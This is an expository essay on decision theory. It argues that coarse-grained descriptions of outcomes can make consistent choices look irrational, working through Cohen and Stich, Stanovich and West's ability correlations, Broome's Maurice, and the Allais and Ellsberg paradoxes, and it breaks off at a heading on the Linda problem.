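Suppose an agent ranks a finite set of fine-grained outcomes from best to worst, without ties, and always takes the higher-ranked of any two on offer. The evaluator sees only each outcome's label, and his model of the agent is coarse-grained if any outcomes share a label. When the agent chooses between outcomes with different labels, the evaluator records which label it chose over which. His record looks consistent if some ranking of the labels fits every entry.

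The record will look consistent whichever pairs the agent faces if and only if no outcome with a different label falls between two outcomes that share a label.

Suppose the agent ranks outcome x above y and y above z, and the evaluator labels x and z "A" and y "B". When the agent chooses x over y, the evaluator records "A over B". When it chooses y over z, he records "B over A". No ranking of the labels fits both records.

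Now suppose that the outcomes under each label form an unbroken stretch of the agent's ranking. Since no outcome has two labels, the stretches don't overlap, and the evaluator can rank the labels in the order of their stretches. Whenever the agent chooses between outcomes with different labels, it takes the one from the higher stretch, so this ranking fits every entry.

An evaluator who visits a woman only at breakfast will record her drinking coffee every time. This consistent record may make him sure that she always drinks coffee, but he will be wrong about what she drinks after dinner.

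Contradictions of this kind are easy to create. If an evaluator merges two of ten outcomes at random, only nine of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours in the agent's ranking, and merging any other pair can produce a contradiction. Evaluators don't merge at random, and everyday labels should do better because things that share a name are often about equally good.

With more labels, the record can contain a cycle. Suppose the woman ranks morning coffee first, then tea, juice and night coffee. An evaluator who labels both coffees "coffee" may record coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, which looks like the pattern a money pump exploits. A trader who believes the record sells her vouchers for drinks. She starts with a voucher for night coffee, pays a little to swap it for juice, pays again for tea, and again for morning coffee. She has moved from her worst outcome to her best,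 and she will refuse to pay for the next swap. The trader thinks she has lost money and is back where she started, because the record doesn't distinguish the two coffees.

Merging different options can also hide a real inconsistency. If someone prefers espresso to latte, latte to cappuccino, and cappuccino to espresso, an evaluator who records all three as "coffee" will not notice the cycle.

### What follows from the argument

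The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices violate a norm only under some description of the agent's options, goals and beliefs.
2. Any usable description treats some different things as the same.
3. Treating different things as the same can make consistent choices violate a norm.
4. So a violation in the evaluator's model does not entail a violation by the agent.

The first premise holds because applying a norm such as transitivity requires deciding which options count as the same. The second holds because no two cups of coffee are exactly alike. If the evaluator counted every cup as a new option, no option would recur and no two choices could conflict. The philosopher John Broome warned that distinctions this fine would leave the norms without content. Even a careful evaluator therefore has to treat some different things as the same before testing anything. The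 coffee drinker's case establishes the third premise, and one possible case is enough because the conclusion is only that an entailment fails.

The argument shows that a coarse model can make an agent appear irrational, but not that one did so in any particular experiment. To show that, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent distinguishes the things he merged and ranks something between them. With the coffee drinker, he could hold the time of day fixed. If her reversals disappear, the merged label probably caused them. If she still switches between coffee and tea on similar mornings, the time of day can't be the explanation.

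*Irrational* (2012) points out that onlookers generally don't know a decision maker's utilities when no money is involved, so they may call a choice irrational because they are wrong about her goals. This gives some reason to expect such mistakes to be common in judgments of everyday decisions, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is mistaken in any particular case.

The premises also don't imply that apparent irrationality always comes from the evaluator's model. They allow for an agent like the espresso drinker, whose preferences cycle even when the evaluator describes them as finely as she does. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in 1981 that some defenders of human rationality recognized only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West noticed that these defenders criticize a task's design when most people give an answer the experimenter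 considers wrong, but never when most people give the answer the experimenter considers right. If experimenters often misdescribe their tasks, some of the apparent successes should be mistakes too.

### Predicting, making consistent and justifying

An evaluator may add a distinction to his model to predict the agent's choices, to show that they are consistent, or to show that they are reasonable. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others.

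| Model of the coffee drinker | Predicts her choices? | Makes them consistent? | Justifies them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks coffee 70% of the time | Her monthly total, but not each choice | No | No |
| She ranks morning coffee, then tea, then night coffee | Each choice | Yes | Not by itself |
| She has that ranking because she wants to sleep and caffeine keeps her awake | Each choice | Yes | Yes, given that she wants to sleep |

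The last two rows make the same predictions, but only the last gives a reason for treating morning and night coffee differently. If she instead chose coffee whenever the mug was blue and tea whenever it was red, a model that included the colour of the mug would predict every choice and remove every contradiction, but it would not explain why the colour mattered to her.

*Irrational* describes a more familiar case, in which a person breaks her own policy. A dieter who has sworn off dessert sees a cake, and for a moment she cares about its taste more than anything else. A model that tracks these shifts could predict that she will eat it, and could even show that eating it was best given how she weighed her options at that moment. The paper still classifies the choice as irrational because it conflicts with her policy, but adds that people who do this aren't necessarily foolish.

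Choices can look irrational because the evaluator's model leaves out relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a foraging animal whose present options may indicate that a food source will soon disappear or that a better one will soon return. Choices that look intransitive to an observer who records only the food can then maximize how much the animal eats over time. To explain the choices this way, the observer needs evidence that the options really do carry that information.

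### Could people turn out to be irrational?

Some philosophers have defended the stronger claim that no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. *Reason and Rationality* summarizes the interpretation of the psychological evidence that they opposed, which is that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple shortcuts instead. L. Jonathan Cohen rejected this interpretation in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). It bothered him partly because the students who do badly in these experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilization.

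Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, sets out Cohen's main argument. Theorists find out which principles of reasoning are correct by collecting people's untutored intuitions about particular inferences and looking for the simplest principles that capture most of them. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions and method. The two theories would therefore coincide, so people's underlying ability must match the correct principles. Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but attributes this to things like inattention and poor memory. Similarly, fluent speakers make grammatical slips even though they know their language.

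Stich replies that people may differ in how they reason, just as they speak different languages. Cohen's method would then produce several norms, and Cohen would have to choose between them. He could say that each person's way of reasoning is right for that person, but this would excuse any inference, however stupid, that someone was disposed to make. Or he could adopt the majority's way of reasoning. But most people probably ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Stich thinks they are wrong to do so. Stich prefers to judge reasoning by the principles that experts accept on reflection.

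This seems to defeat Cohen's guarantee, although Stich's alternative is less helpful when the experts disagree, as they do about several of the experiments. Cohen defends people's rationality by tying the norm to their intuitions, so his argument, unlike the one about coffee, does not depend on an evaluator having merged two outcomes.

Donald Davidson's principle of charity holds that an interpreter trying to work out what a stranger believes from what she says and does has to assume that she is mostly right and mostly coherent by his own standards. If she asks for "coffee" and seems delighted every time someone brings her tea, he should suspect that she uses the word differently before he concludes that she contradicts herself. In a passage that Stich quotes, Davidson says that you can have a belief he attributes to you only if you have "a pattern of beliefs much like mine".

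This gives an evaluator a reason to check his description before he accuses anyone of inconsistency. But it applies to a person's beliefs as a whole and allows many particular mistakes. Davidson also argued that most of a person's beliefs must be true, because an omniscient interpreter could understand her only by sharing most of them. Stich objects that this assumes the interpreter *could* understand her, which he could do only if most of her beliefs were already true.

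Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting behavior that assumes rationality. An observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that talk of beliefs also gets its meaning from this method, so describing someone as believing contradictory things is unstable. If he is right, a creature that inferred irrationally would not really have beliefs, and so would not really be inferring.

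Stich's counterexample is Peter Wason's selection task. In a common version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A also has a 3. The answer is the A and the 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 3, or just the A. In one group of 128 students given a similar version, only five were right. Stich says that some participants clearly understand the problem and still vigorously defend the wrong cards, and that we can coherently say they believe what they defend. He thinks we can attribute beliefs to anyone relevantly similar to us, including someone who makes mistakes we can imagine making.

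Dennett also expects evolved creatures to reason well, because true beliefs generally help an animal to survive. Stich responds by citing experiments in which rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and later became ill from radiation. The rats avoided the flavour from then on, though it had done them no harm. Stich guesses that most illnesses among wild rats don't come from distinctively flavoured food either. If so, rats that follow this strategy are usually wrong about what made them ill. Natural selection could still favour the strategy, since eating poison harms a rat more than missing a safe meal does. An evaluator who scored the rat on accuracy would then be using the wrong goal to explain why the strategy exists.

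### How charity can make limited agents look worse

The intentional stance has particular trouble with agents that have limited computing power. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, points out that it would predict an excellent result for any first-year logic student who wants to answer the questions correctly. It also assumes logical omniscience, so a student who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory would count as believing every theorem. When she gets one wrong, a method meant to portray her as rational makes her seem to contradict something she already believes.

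This is coarse-graining applied to beliefs. The observer has merged what the student believes with what follows from it, although the student can tell the two apart. Dennett also treats a belief as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world. On that definition, any two mathematical truths are the same belief, because both are true in every possible world.

Dennett's remedy is to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. Jago asks how far to revise, and finds no good general answer. Under one proposal, based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, each agent has a level of logical competence and recognizes every valid sentence up to a corresponding level of complexity. But a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may understand very complex claims in that area and miss simpler ones elsewhere, so no single level fits her. The proposal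 also implies that she can recognize every logical truth without quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), however long it is.

Jago's own rule is that an observer shouldn't attribute a belief to an agent who couldn't assent to it, given the agent's cognitive limits. He would define beliefs roughly by what the agent could work out with a set amount of time or memory. This avoids the absurd predictions about the logic student, but the observer needs to know her limits before saying what she believes.

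### Evidence from individual differences

None of these arguments can establish what went wrong in a particular experiment. Stanovich and West tried to find out by looking at which people gave the expected answer. If people departed from the norm entirely because of momentary lapses, a person's errors on one task shouldn't predict her errors on another. If they departed from it because they lacked computing power, people with more cognitive ability should do better. Stanovich and West measured ability mainly by total scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test.

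Lapses explained only a small part of the apparent irrationality. In two studies, students' results on a range of reasoning tasks correlated with one another at about .25 to .40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Computing power, judged by the correlation between SAT scores and performance on each task, mattered more.

| Task | First study (about 180 students) | Second study (about 530 students) |
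|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a conclusion follows when its believability is misleading | .47 | .41 |
| Wason's selection task | .39 | not included |
| Preferring statistics to a vivid anecdote | .35 | .38 |
| Evaluating arguments regardless of one's own opinion | .36 | .37 |
| Detecting whether two things vary together | not included | .24 |
| Avoiding a poor way of testing a hypothesis | not included | .22 |
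| Not judging a decision by its lucky or unlucky result | not included | .17 |
| Not judging a decision more harshly because a better result is easy to imagine | not included | .21 |

A combined score for the second study correlated with SAT scores at .55, which corresponds to about 30% of the variation between students. But on every task, some students whose SAT scores were below the group's average gave the expected answer, so a lack of ability rarely made that answer impossible.

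The same method can test the norm. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky suggested that people who understand a sound principle better should be readier to accept it. When they gave people arguments for and against the independence axiom, people found the arguments against it at least as compelling. Stanovich and West extended the idea to ability, arguing that if more able people are *less* likely to give the supposedly correct answer, the experimenter may have the wrong norm. Cohen had earlier defended ordinary reasoners with a similar argument, citing a study in which more intelligent people were no less prone to an alleged bias.

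One of Stanovich and West's problems concerned a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would flag the one who is ill and about 50 who aren't, so someone with a positive result has just under a 2% chance of being ill. Students who gave answers above 90% had higher cognitive ability than those who gave answers below 10%, which seems to count against the standard norm. But the pattern partly reversed when Stanovich and West removed the phrase "false positive rate" from the question. Perhaps some able students had misread the phrase to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong, which would make 95% the right answer. If so, the original pattern may not be evidence against the norm.

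On other disputed problems, the more able students agreed with the experimenters. In one, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and rank statements about her by probability. Many rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although the first can't be true unless the second is. Critics suggested that people take the shorter statement to imply that she is not active in the movement. If that were the more intelligent reading, one might expect the more able students to adopt it, but the 121 of the 150 students who ranked the longer statement higher had an average SAT score 82 points below that of the other 29.

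The selection task produced a similar gap. On a version about destinations, the 17 students who answered correctly averaged 1,270 on the SAT, while the 197 who didn't averaged 1,187. The gap was smaller for two rules whose meaning is little disputed. It was 36 points when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, and 9 points, which was not statistically significant, when the rule was that a manager must approve large sales.

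These results make it harder to argue that the experimenters' reading was unreasonable. They don't settle the matter, because students who habitually take words literally and ignore context, as the experimenters expected, may also score higher on the SAT. Stanovich and West partly accept this. They suggest that the conversational reading comes from fast, automatic thinking that suits social life, while slower analytic thinking better serves a person's own goals when the two conflict. Even among students in the top quarter for ability, 55.6% made the error about Linda.

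Researchers also dispute what such tests measure. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the usual correlations between intelligence and tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35, low enough for intelligent people to reason badly quite often. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, ask whether rationality is distinct from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. If it isn't, the correlations show mainly that two kinds of reasoning test agree. That would support the experimenters' answers but not the idea that rationality is a separate trait.

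Stanovich and West think that some people really are systematically irrational. After they controlled for cognitive ability, performance on different tasks was still correlated, and it also correlated with questionnaire measures of how people manage their beliefs. Random lapses and limited computing power can't explain these correlations. But a habit of reading questions in a certain way might, since someone with that habit would bring it to every task.

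Even when an answer is sensible given how the agent read the question, that reading could be mistaken. The political scientist Howard Margolis agreed that people usually give sensible answers to some question, but argued that it can be wildly different from the one the experimenter asked. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, observed that people are much better at recognizing a rational conclusion than at producing one. He proposed that they often start from an incomplete specification of the problem. If so, the agent's model is the coarse one, because it omits a distinction that the evaluator kept.

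## Leaving out what the agent cares about

Sensible choices can look inconsistent to an evaluator who overlooks something the agent cares about. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in 1993. A guest is offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake, and she takes the medium one. On another day she is offered only a small and a medium piece, and she takes the small one. If the evaluator describes the pieces by size alone, the guest's choices violate the contraction property, which requires that an agent who chooses an option from a menu still choose it when other options are removed.

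Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that this property is even more basic than transitivity. An agent satisfies it if she compares options in some fixed way and takes the best one, even if her comparisons aren't transitive. The guest's choices don't fit any fixed comparison of sizes.

She is probably being polite by never taking the biggest piece, so she takes the medium piece only when a larger one is available. This is an example of menu dependence, in which an agent's ranking of an option changes with the other options available. In another of Sen's examples, a woman would rather go to an acquaintance's home for tea than stay away, but she stays away if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something new about her host from the offer of cocaine, whereas the cake menu affects what counts as good manners.

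The evaluator can make the guest's choices consistent by describing her options more fully, for example by including what each choice leaves for other people. "The medium piece, leaving a large one" is then a different option from "the medium piece, leaving only a small one". The two menus no longer share any options, so she satisfies the contraction property vacuously, because it has nothing to apply to.

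Another way is to describe each piece by its rank, so that she takes the second-largest piece both times. The largest and second-largest pieces are on both the menu of two and the menu of three, so the property applies and requires the choice she makes. Baccelli and Mongin therefore seem wrong to think that she satisfies it only vacuously under this description too. However, the evaluator now ignores the pieces' actual sizes, since "second-largest" covers a medium piece on one day and a small piece on the other.

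### Maurice's holidays

In John Broome's example, Maurice's preferences form a full cycle. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly. Turning them down for Rome doesn't bother him, since that seems cultured.

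Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, shows how splitting "home" into two outcomes removes the cycle. Maurice's ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. Home, when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative is mountaineering

Rome and mountaineering lie between the two ways of staying home, so an evaluator who records both as "home" will see a cycle.

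### The Allais paradox

The best-known dispute over redescription concerns a pair of choices that the French economist Allais published in 1953. The prizes are in millions of francs.

| Choice | Gamble | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| A or B | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C or D | C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| C or D | D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

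Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably choose A and D. Later researchers mostly treated the example as evidence of how people actually choose, but Mongin argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant it as a claim about the "rational man" rather than the "real man".

No one who maximizes expected utility can strictly prefer both A and D. If she prefers A to B, then:

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

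Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives:

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

If she prefers D to C, then:

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives:

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

This contradicts the result for A and B whatever utilities she assigns to the prizes, so ordinary caution about money can't explain her choices.

It helps to imagine that a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls settles each gamble.

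| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom, requires the agent to ignore any balls on which both gambles pay the same. Without balls 12–100, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

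Allais gave two reasons for treating the choices differently. First, A offers a large sum for certain, which a prudent person may value more than a chance at a larger one. Second, the 1% chance of nothing has less psychological effect in D, where it is part of a 90% chance of nothing, than in B, where it is the only chance of nothing.

Defenders of expected utility can use these reasons to redescribe the outcomes. Someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 will regret it, because A would have made her rich. She would feel less regret if she drew ball 11 after choosing D, because she would probably have won nothing anyway. The evaluator should therefore distinguish "nothing, with regret" from plain "nothing". Suppose the agent's utilities are 0 for nothing, 100 for 100 million, 120 for 500 million and −200 for nothing with regret. Then A is worth 100, B is worth 12 + 89 − 2 = 99, C is worth 11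 and D is worth 12, so she maximizes expected utility by choosing A over B and D over C.

Some defenders appeal to disappointment instead. A person feels regret when the other gamble would have paid more on the same ball, and disappointment when the same gamble would have paid more on a different ball. Including either feeling in the description of the outcomes makes the choices consistent as they stand. Savage, however, thought the choices were a mistake to correct, and experimenters have since tested whether people will revise them.

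### The emptiness problem

If an evaluator may always add a feeling to the description of an outcome, any choices can count as consistent. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that one outcome of zero would then no longer be the same as another.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates the problem with an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a high return. He prefers Fiat stock to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain stocks when certain others are on offer. The recipe that rescued Maurice works just as well for Herb:

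1. Herb's preferences among the three stocks form a cycle.
2. The evaluator redescribes each stock to include the alternative, so that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.
3. Each new outcome now appears in only one of the choices, so no two choices can conflict.
4. The same steps work for any preferences between pairs of options.
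5. So if any redescription is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.

*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) uses this argument against a view of rationality that descends from David Hume. Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think no preferences are irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. A moderate Humean might forbid cycles, but unless she limits how options can be redescribed, any cycle can pass as a consistent ranking. If she limits this by requiring Maurice to be indifferent between two ways of staying home, she is calling a single preference irrational. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

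The money pump doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Maurice is booked to go mountaineering. He pays a little to switch to Rome and a little more to stay home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up where he began, although his ranking of the four finer outcomes is transitive. Broome considers this unfair because the trader's offer itself made staying home worse. He compares the offer to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader has no special knowledge and uses no trick, so if transitivity is supposed to protect people from such trades, it should protect Maurice.

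### Limits on redescription

Broome proposed two ways to avoid the emptiness problem. Under his principle of individuation by justifiers, an evaluator should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. Alternatively, the evaluator may draw any distinction, but under *rational requirements of indifference*, the agent must rank two outcomes equally unless they differ in such a way.

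Suppose that avoiding cowardice is not a good enough reason for Maurice's preference. Under the principle of individuation, "home" is then a single outcome, and his preferences remain cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, "home" is two outcomes, but he has to rank them equally, which is inconsistent with ranking Rome and mountaineering between them. If avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason, he is consistent under both rules.

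It is hard to decide which reasons are good enough. For Broome, it depends on whether the difference affects how good the outcome is. Filipović imagines Maurice turning down a mountaineering trip and then feeling silly as he watches a documentary about mountains at home. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes staying home worse in Broome's sense without first deciding whether Maurice's preference is rational, which is what the rule was supposed to settle.

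Broome's principle also makes some preferences impossible to describe. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who prefers one outcome to another even though rationality requires her to be indifferent between them. She chooses the one she prefers and would pay to get it. An evaluator who must treat the two outcomes as the same can't represent what she is doing. Schwarz thinks it is better to say that her desire is irrational but she acts rationally given that desire.

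This seems right, and it suggests that Broome's rules concern whether Maurice *should* mind looking like a coward, while the evaluator is asking whether he *does*. James Dreier made the converse point that an agent's choices don't become rational just because someone could have made them for a good reason. If the guest took the smaller piece of cake because she misjudged the sizes, it doesn't matter that a polite person would have done the same.

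Dreier proposed a test based on the agent's actual preferences. If Maurice really has the four-outcome ranking, he prefers "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is available, the alternative to home is no longer Rome. But he can imagine staying home without the cowardice and ask whether he would like it better than mountaineering. His preferences are transitive if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he had never noticed the cycle.

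Mamou gives two counterexamples. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Nothing suggests that she would prefer "home, when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering, so she may fail the test even though her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette except that her relief at avoiding homesickness in Rome outweighs her love of skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou thinks passing doesn't justify her cycle, because her reason concerns the relation between Rome and home.

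The counterexamples are less damaging if Dreier may split a different outcome. Mauricette distinguishes between going to Rome when the alternative is mountaineering and going to Rome when the alternative is home. She ranks the first above mountaineering, mountaineering above home, and home above the second. If Dreier asked whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying home, she would presumably say yes. But he has to know which outcome to split before he can choose the right question. Mamou considers having the agent make all the imaginary comparisons, but objects that this demands too much of her.

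The test may also be too easy to pass. Filipović points out that Herb could sincerely prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, which would make his preferences transitive by Dreier's standard. An evaluator can still criticize Herb without appealing to transitivity. Broome notes that moderate Humeans also require preferences about means to fit preferences about ends. If Herb wants only a high return, and Fiat's return doesn't depend on the alternative, he has no reason to rank Fiat differently when the alternative changes. If he insists that he also cares about the pairing, a high return was not his only objective, and the evaluator's model of his goals was wrong.

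Baccelli and Mongin favor a rule based on actual preferences over Broome's rule, but they doubt that questioning the agent will always work. Maurice can say whether he minds looking like a coward. But someone facing Allais's gambles might say she would regret choosing B, and this wouldn't show that she thinks of "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome. The theorist draws that distinction, and the agent may not understand it.

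Mamou answers that anyone who applies decision theory assumes that the description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. A textbook that describes a bet on the colour of a ball only by its payoffs, for example, assumes that the bettor doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. Maurice can say that either the three-outcome or the four-outcome description captures what matters to him, but not both. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is right and consistent if the four-outcome one is. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, so Mamou calls for a separate theory of representation.

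This correctly locates the disagreement, but it doesn't exclude Herb, who cares a lot about which stocks appear together. Filipović doubts that any separate theory could exclude Herb while still letting agents decide what is relevant. He suggests describing options coarsely, as things people can choose and exchange regardless of what else is available, and accepting that transitivity is not a requirement in every domain. Maurice's preferences would then really be cyclic, but not irrational. Transitivity would stay meaningful in the domains where it applies, but someone would still have to specify which domains those are.

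### Three defects

Baccelli and Mongin argue that these rules miss the main problems with redescription. They identify three defects:

- **Triviality.** In the Allais case, the sure-thing principle links the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D only if the prizes on ball 11 match. After the redescription they don't, so the agent satisfies the principle vacuously. A real explanation would start from one of her choices and show why the other follows.
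- **Incompleteness.** Someone who regrets missing 100 million on ball 11 should also regret choosing A when one of balls 1–10 comes up, since B would have paid 500 million. The usual redescription leaves this out.
- **Isolation.** Decision theorists have developed detailed theories of regret and disappointment, but people who redescribe outcomes rarely use them.

To remedy this, they develop each redescription using those theories and check whether it still works. For the cake, they use a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which a norm forbids some options on each menu. The guest satisfies a suitably revised contraction property, but only vacuously, because politeness rules out the medium piece when it is the largest.

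Regret is less successful at explaining the Allais choices of A and D. Under one theory of regret, the agent should find the largest regret each gamble could cause and choose the gamble for which it is smallest. With the earlier utilities of 0, 100 and 120, the largest regret from choosing A is 20, when she misses 500 million, and the largest from choosing B is 100, when she misses 100 million, so she should choose A. The largest regrets from C and D are also 20 and 100, so she should choose C, not D. Balls 12–100 make no difference because the two gambles in each choice pay the same on them. More sophisticated theories of regret that compare the gambles ball by ball give the same result.

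A theory of disappointment can produce Allais's choices, because the agent's disappointment depends on what the same gamble would have paid on other balls. Suppose the agent values each gamble at its average prize minus 1.1 times the average amount by which her prize falls short of that average.

| Gamble | Average prize | Average shortfall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 139 | 36.1 | 99.3 |
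| C | 11 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 50 | 45 | 0.5 |

She chooses A and D. This example works only for penalties between about 1.08 and 1.11, although the range is wider if disappointment grows less than in proportion to the shortfall. Baccelli and Mongin instead compare the worst result of each gamble, but their rule ranks C above D. Both gambles can pay nothing, and winning nothing is less disappointing in C, where the average prize is 11 million, than in D, where it is 50 million.

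Their dilemma is that the theory of regret satisfies the sure-thing principle but doesn't produce Allais's choices, while the theory of disappointment produces the choices but violates the principle. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the principle to hold for amounts of money, but less serious for someone who includes disappointment in the outcomes. The values in the table are expected utilities if each outcome consists of a prize and a shortfall, and its utility is the prize minus 1.1 times the shortfall. But the charge of triviality remains, because the principle no longer connects the two choices.

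Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, raise a further objection by splitting the gambles into stages. B is equivalent to an 89% chance of 100 million and an 11% chance of entering a second draw, which pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. D is the same except that the 89% chance is of nothing. Someone who loses the second draw has narrowly missed 500 million in either case, so it is unclear why she should feel worse if she chose B. If she doesn't, the redescription fails. If she does, she cares about more than the probabilities of the final outcomes, which are all that matter in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But the argument assumes that once she reaches the second draw, she no longer cares about what came before, and someone prone to regret might still care.

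### Why the Ellsberg case fares better

In a simplified version of a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person chooses between betting $100 on red and betting it on black, then between betting it on "red or yellow" and on "black or yellow". Ellsberg chose red and "black or yellow". If people bet on whatever they think more likely, the first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black. The second implies the opposite, since yellow counts equally on both sides, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

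Ellsberg proposed that people prefer known chances to unknown ones. The chance of red is exactly one third and the chance of "black or yellow" exactly two thirds, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. An evaluator who assigns black a single probability of one third overlooks this difference.

The redescription separates uncertainty about the mix from uncertainty about which ball comes out. In theories of second-order expected utility, developed by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji among others, the agent then evaluates a bet in two steps. It calculates its expected utility for each possible mix, then transforms those values before averaging them. The table uses the square root as the transformation and assumes that each unknown ball is equally likely to be black or yellow.

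| Bet | Chance of winning if two are black (1/4) | If one is black and one yellow (1/2) | If two are yellow (1/4) | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.493 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.803 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

Someone who averages the possible chances of winning is indifferent in both choices. Someone who averages the square roots of those chances prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as Ellsberg did, because a wider spread of chances with the same average has a lower average square root.

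Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most successful of their cases. The choices follow from a general theory, and the redescription covers the whole problem. But it succeeds by redescribing the agent's uncertainty, while the outcomes are still amounts of money. It also abandons expected utility when the two kinds of uncertainty are taken together. In 2020 they counted this against the strategy, concluding that nobody can resolve the paradox without leaving expected utility theory. By 2021 they considered the departure small enough for the strategy to serve its original purpose.

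### Was utility ever about money?

Schwarz thinks much of this dispute is verbal. Economists want to predict how consumers behave, so they define utility over material goods and look for regularities. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how someone should act given her goals and information, so for them utility covers everything she ultimately cares about, including politeness, fairness, safety and regret. On this view, money alone was never a complete description of Allais's outcomes, so including the agent's other concerns does not redescribe them. One alternative is to treat an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the agent performed it.

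Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. He thinks that anyone who wants predictions can keep the expected utility rule and restrict the utility function. For example, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory changes the rule so that an agent can care about risk in a constrained way, but according to Schwarz, Richard Pettigrew showed in 2015 how to rephrase her theory with the ordinary rule and a restricted utility function. Mongin and Baccelli call the same approach "utterly unpractical" for regret and disappointment, because the theorist would have to define utility over every combination of prize and feeling. Their objection is about convenience and doesn't show that an agent who cares about regret is irrational.

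The reply makes it harder to show that an agent is irrational, because a cycle in her choices is no longer enough. But if an evaluator defends those choices by naming a feeling, that feeling should affect her other choices too. If the guest took the smaller piece of cake out of politeness, she should take a bigger one when the host tells her that everyone else has eaten. If she still takes the smaller one, she may have had a reason other than politeness, such as not being very hungry.

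## Misreading what the agent believes or was asked

The guest who took the smaller piece of cake looked inconsistent because the evaluator had overlooked one of her goals. An evaluator can also know what someone wants but misjudge what that person believes, or what question they think they are answering. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether evaluators made this mistake in several well-known experiments.

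### Linda and the meaning of "probable"

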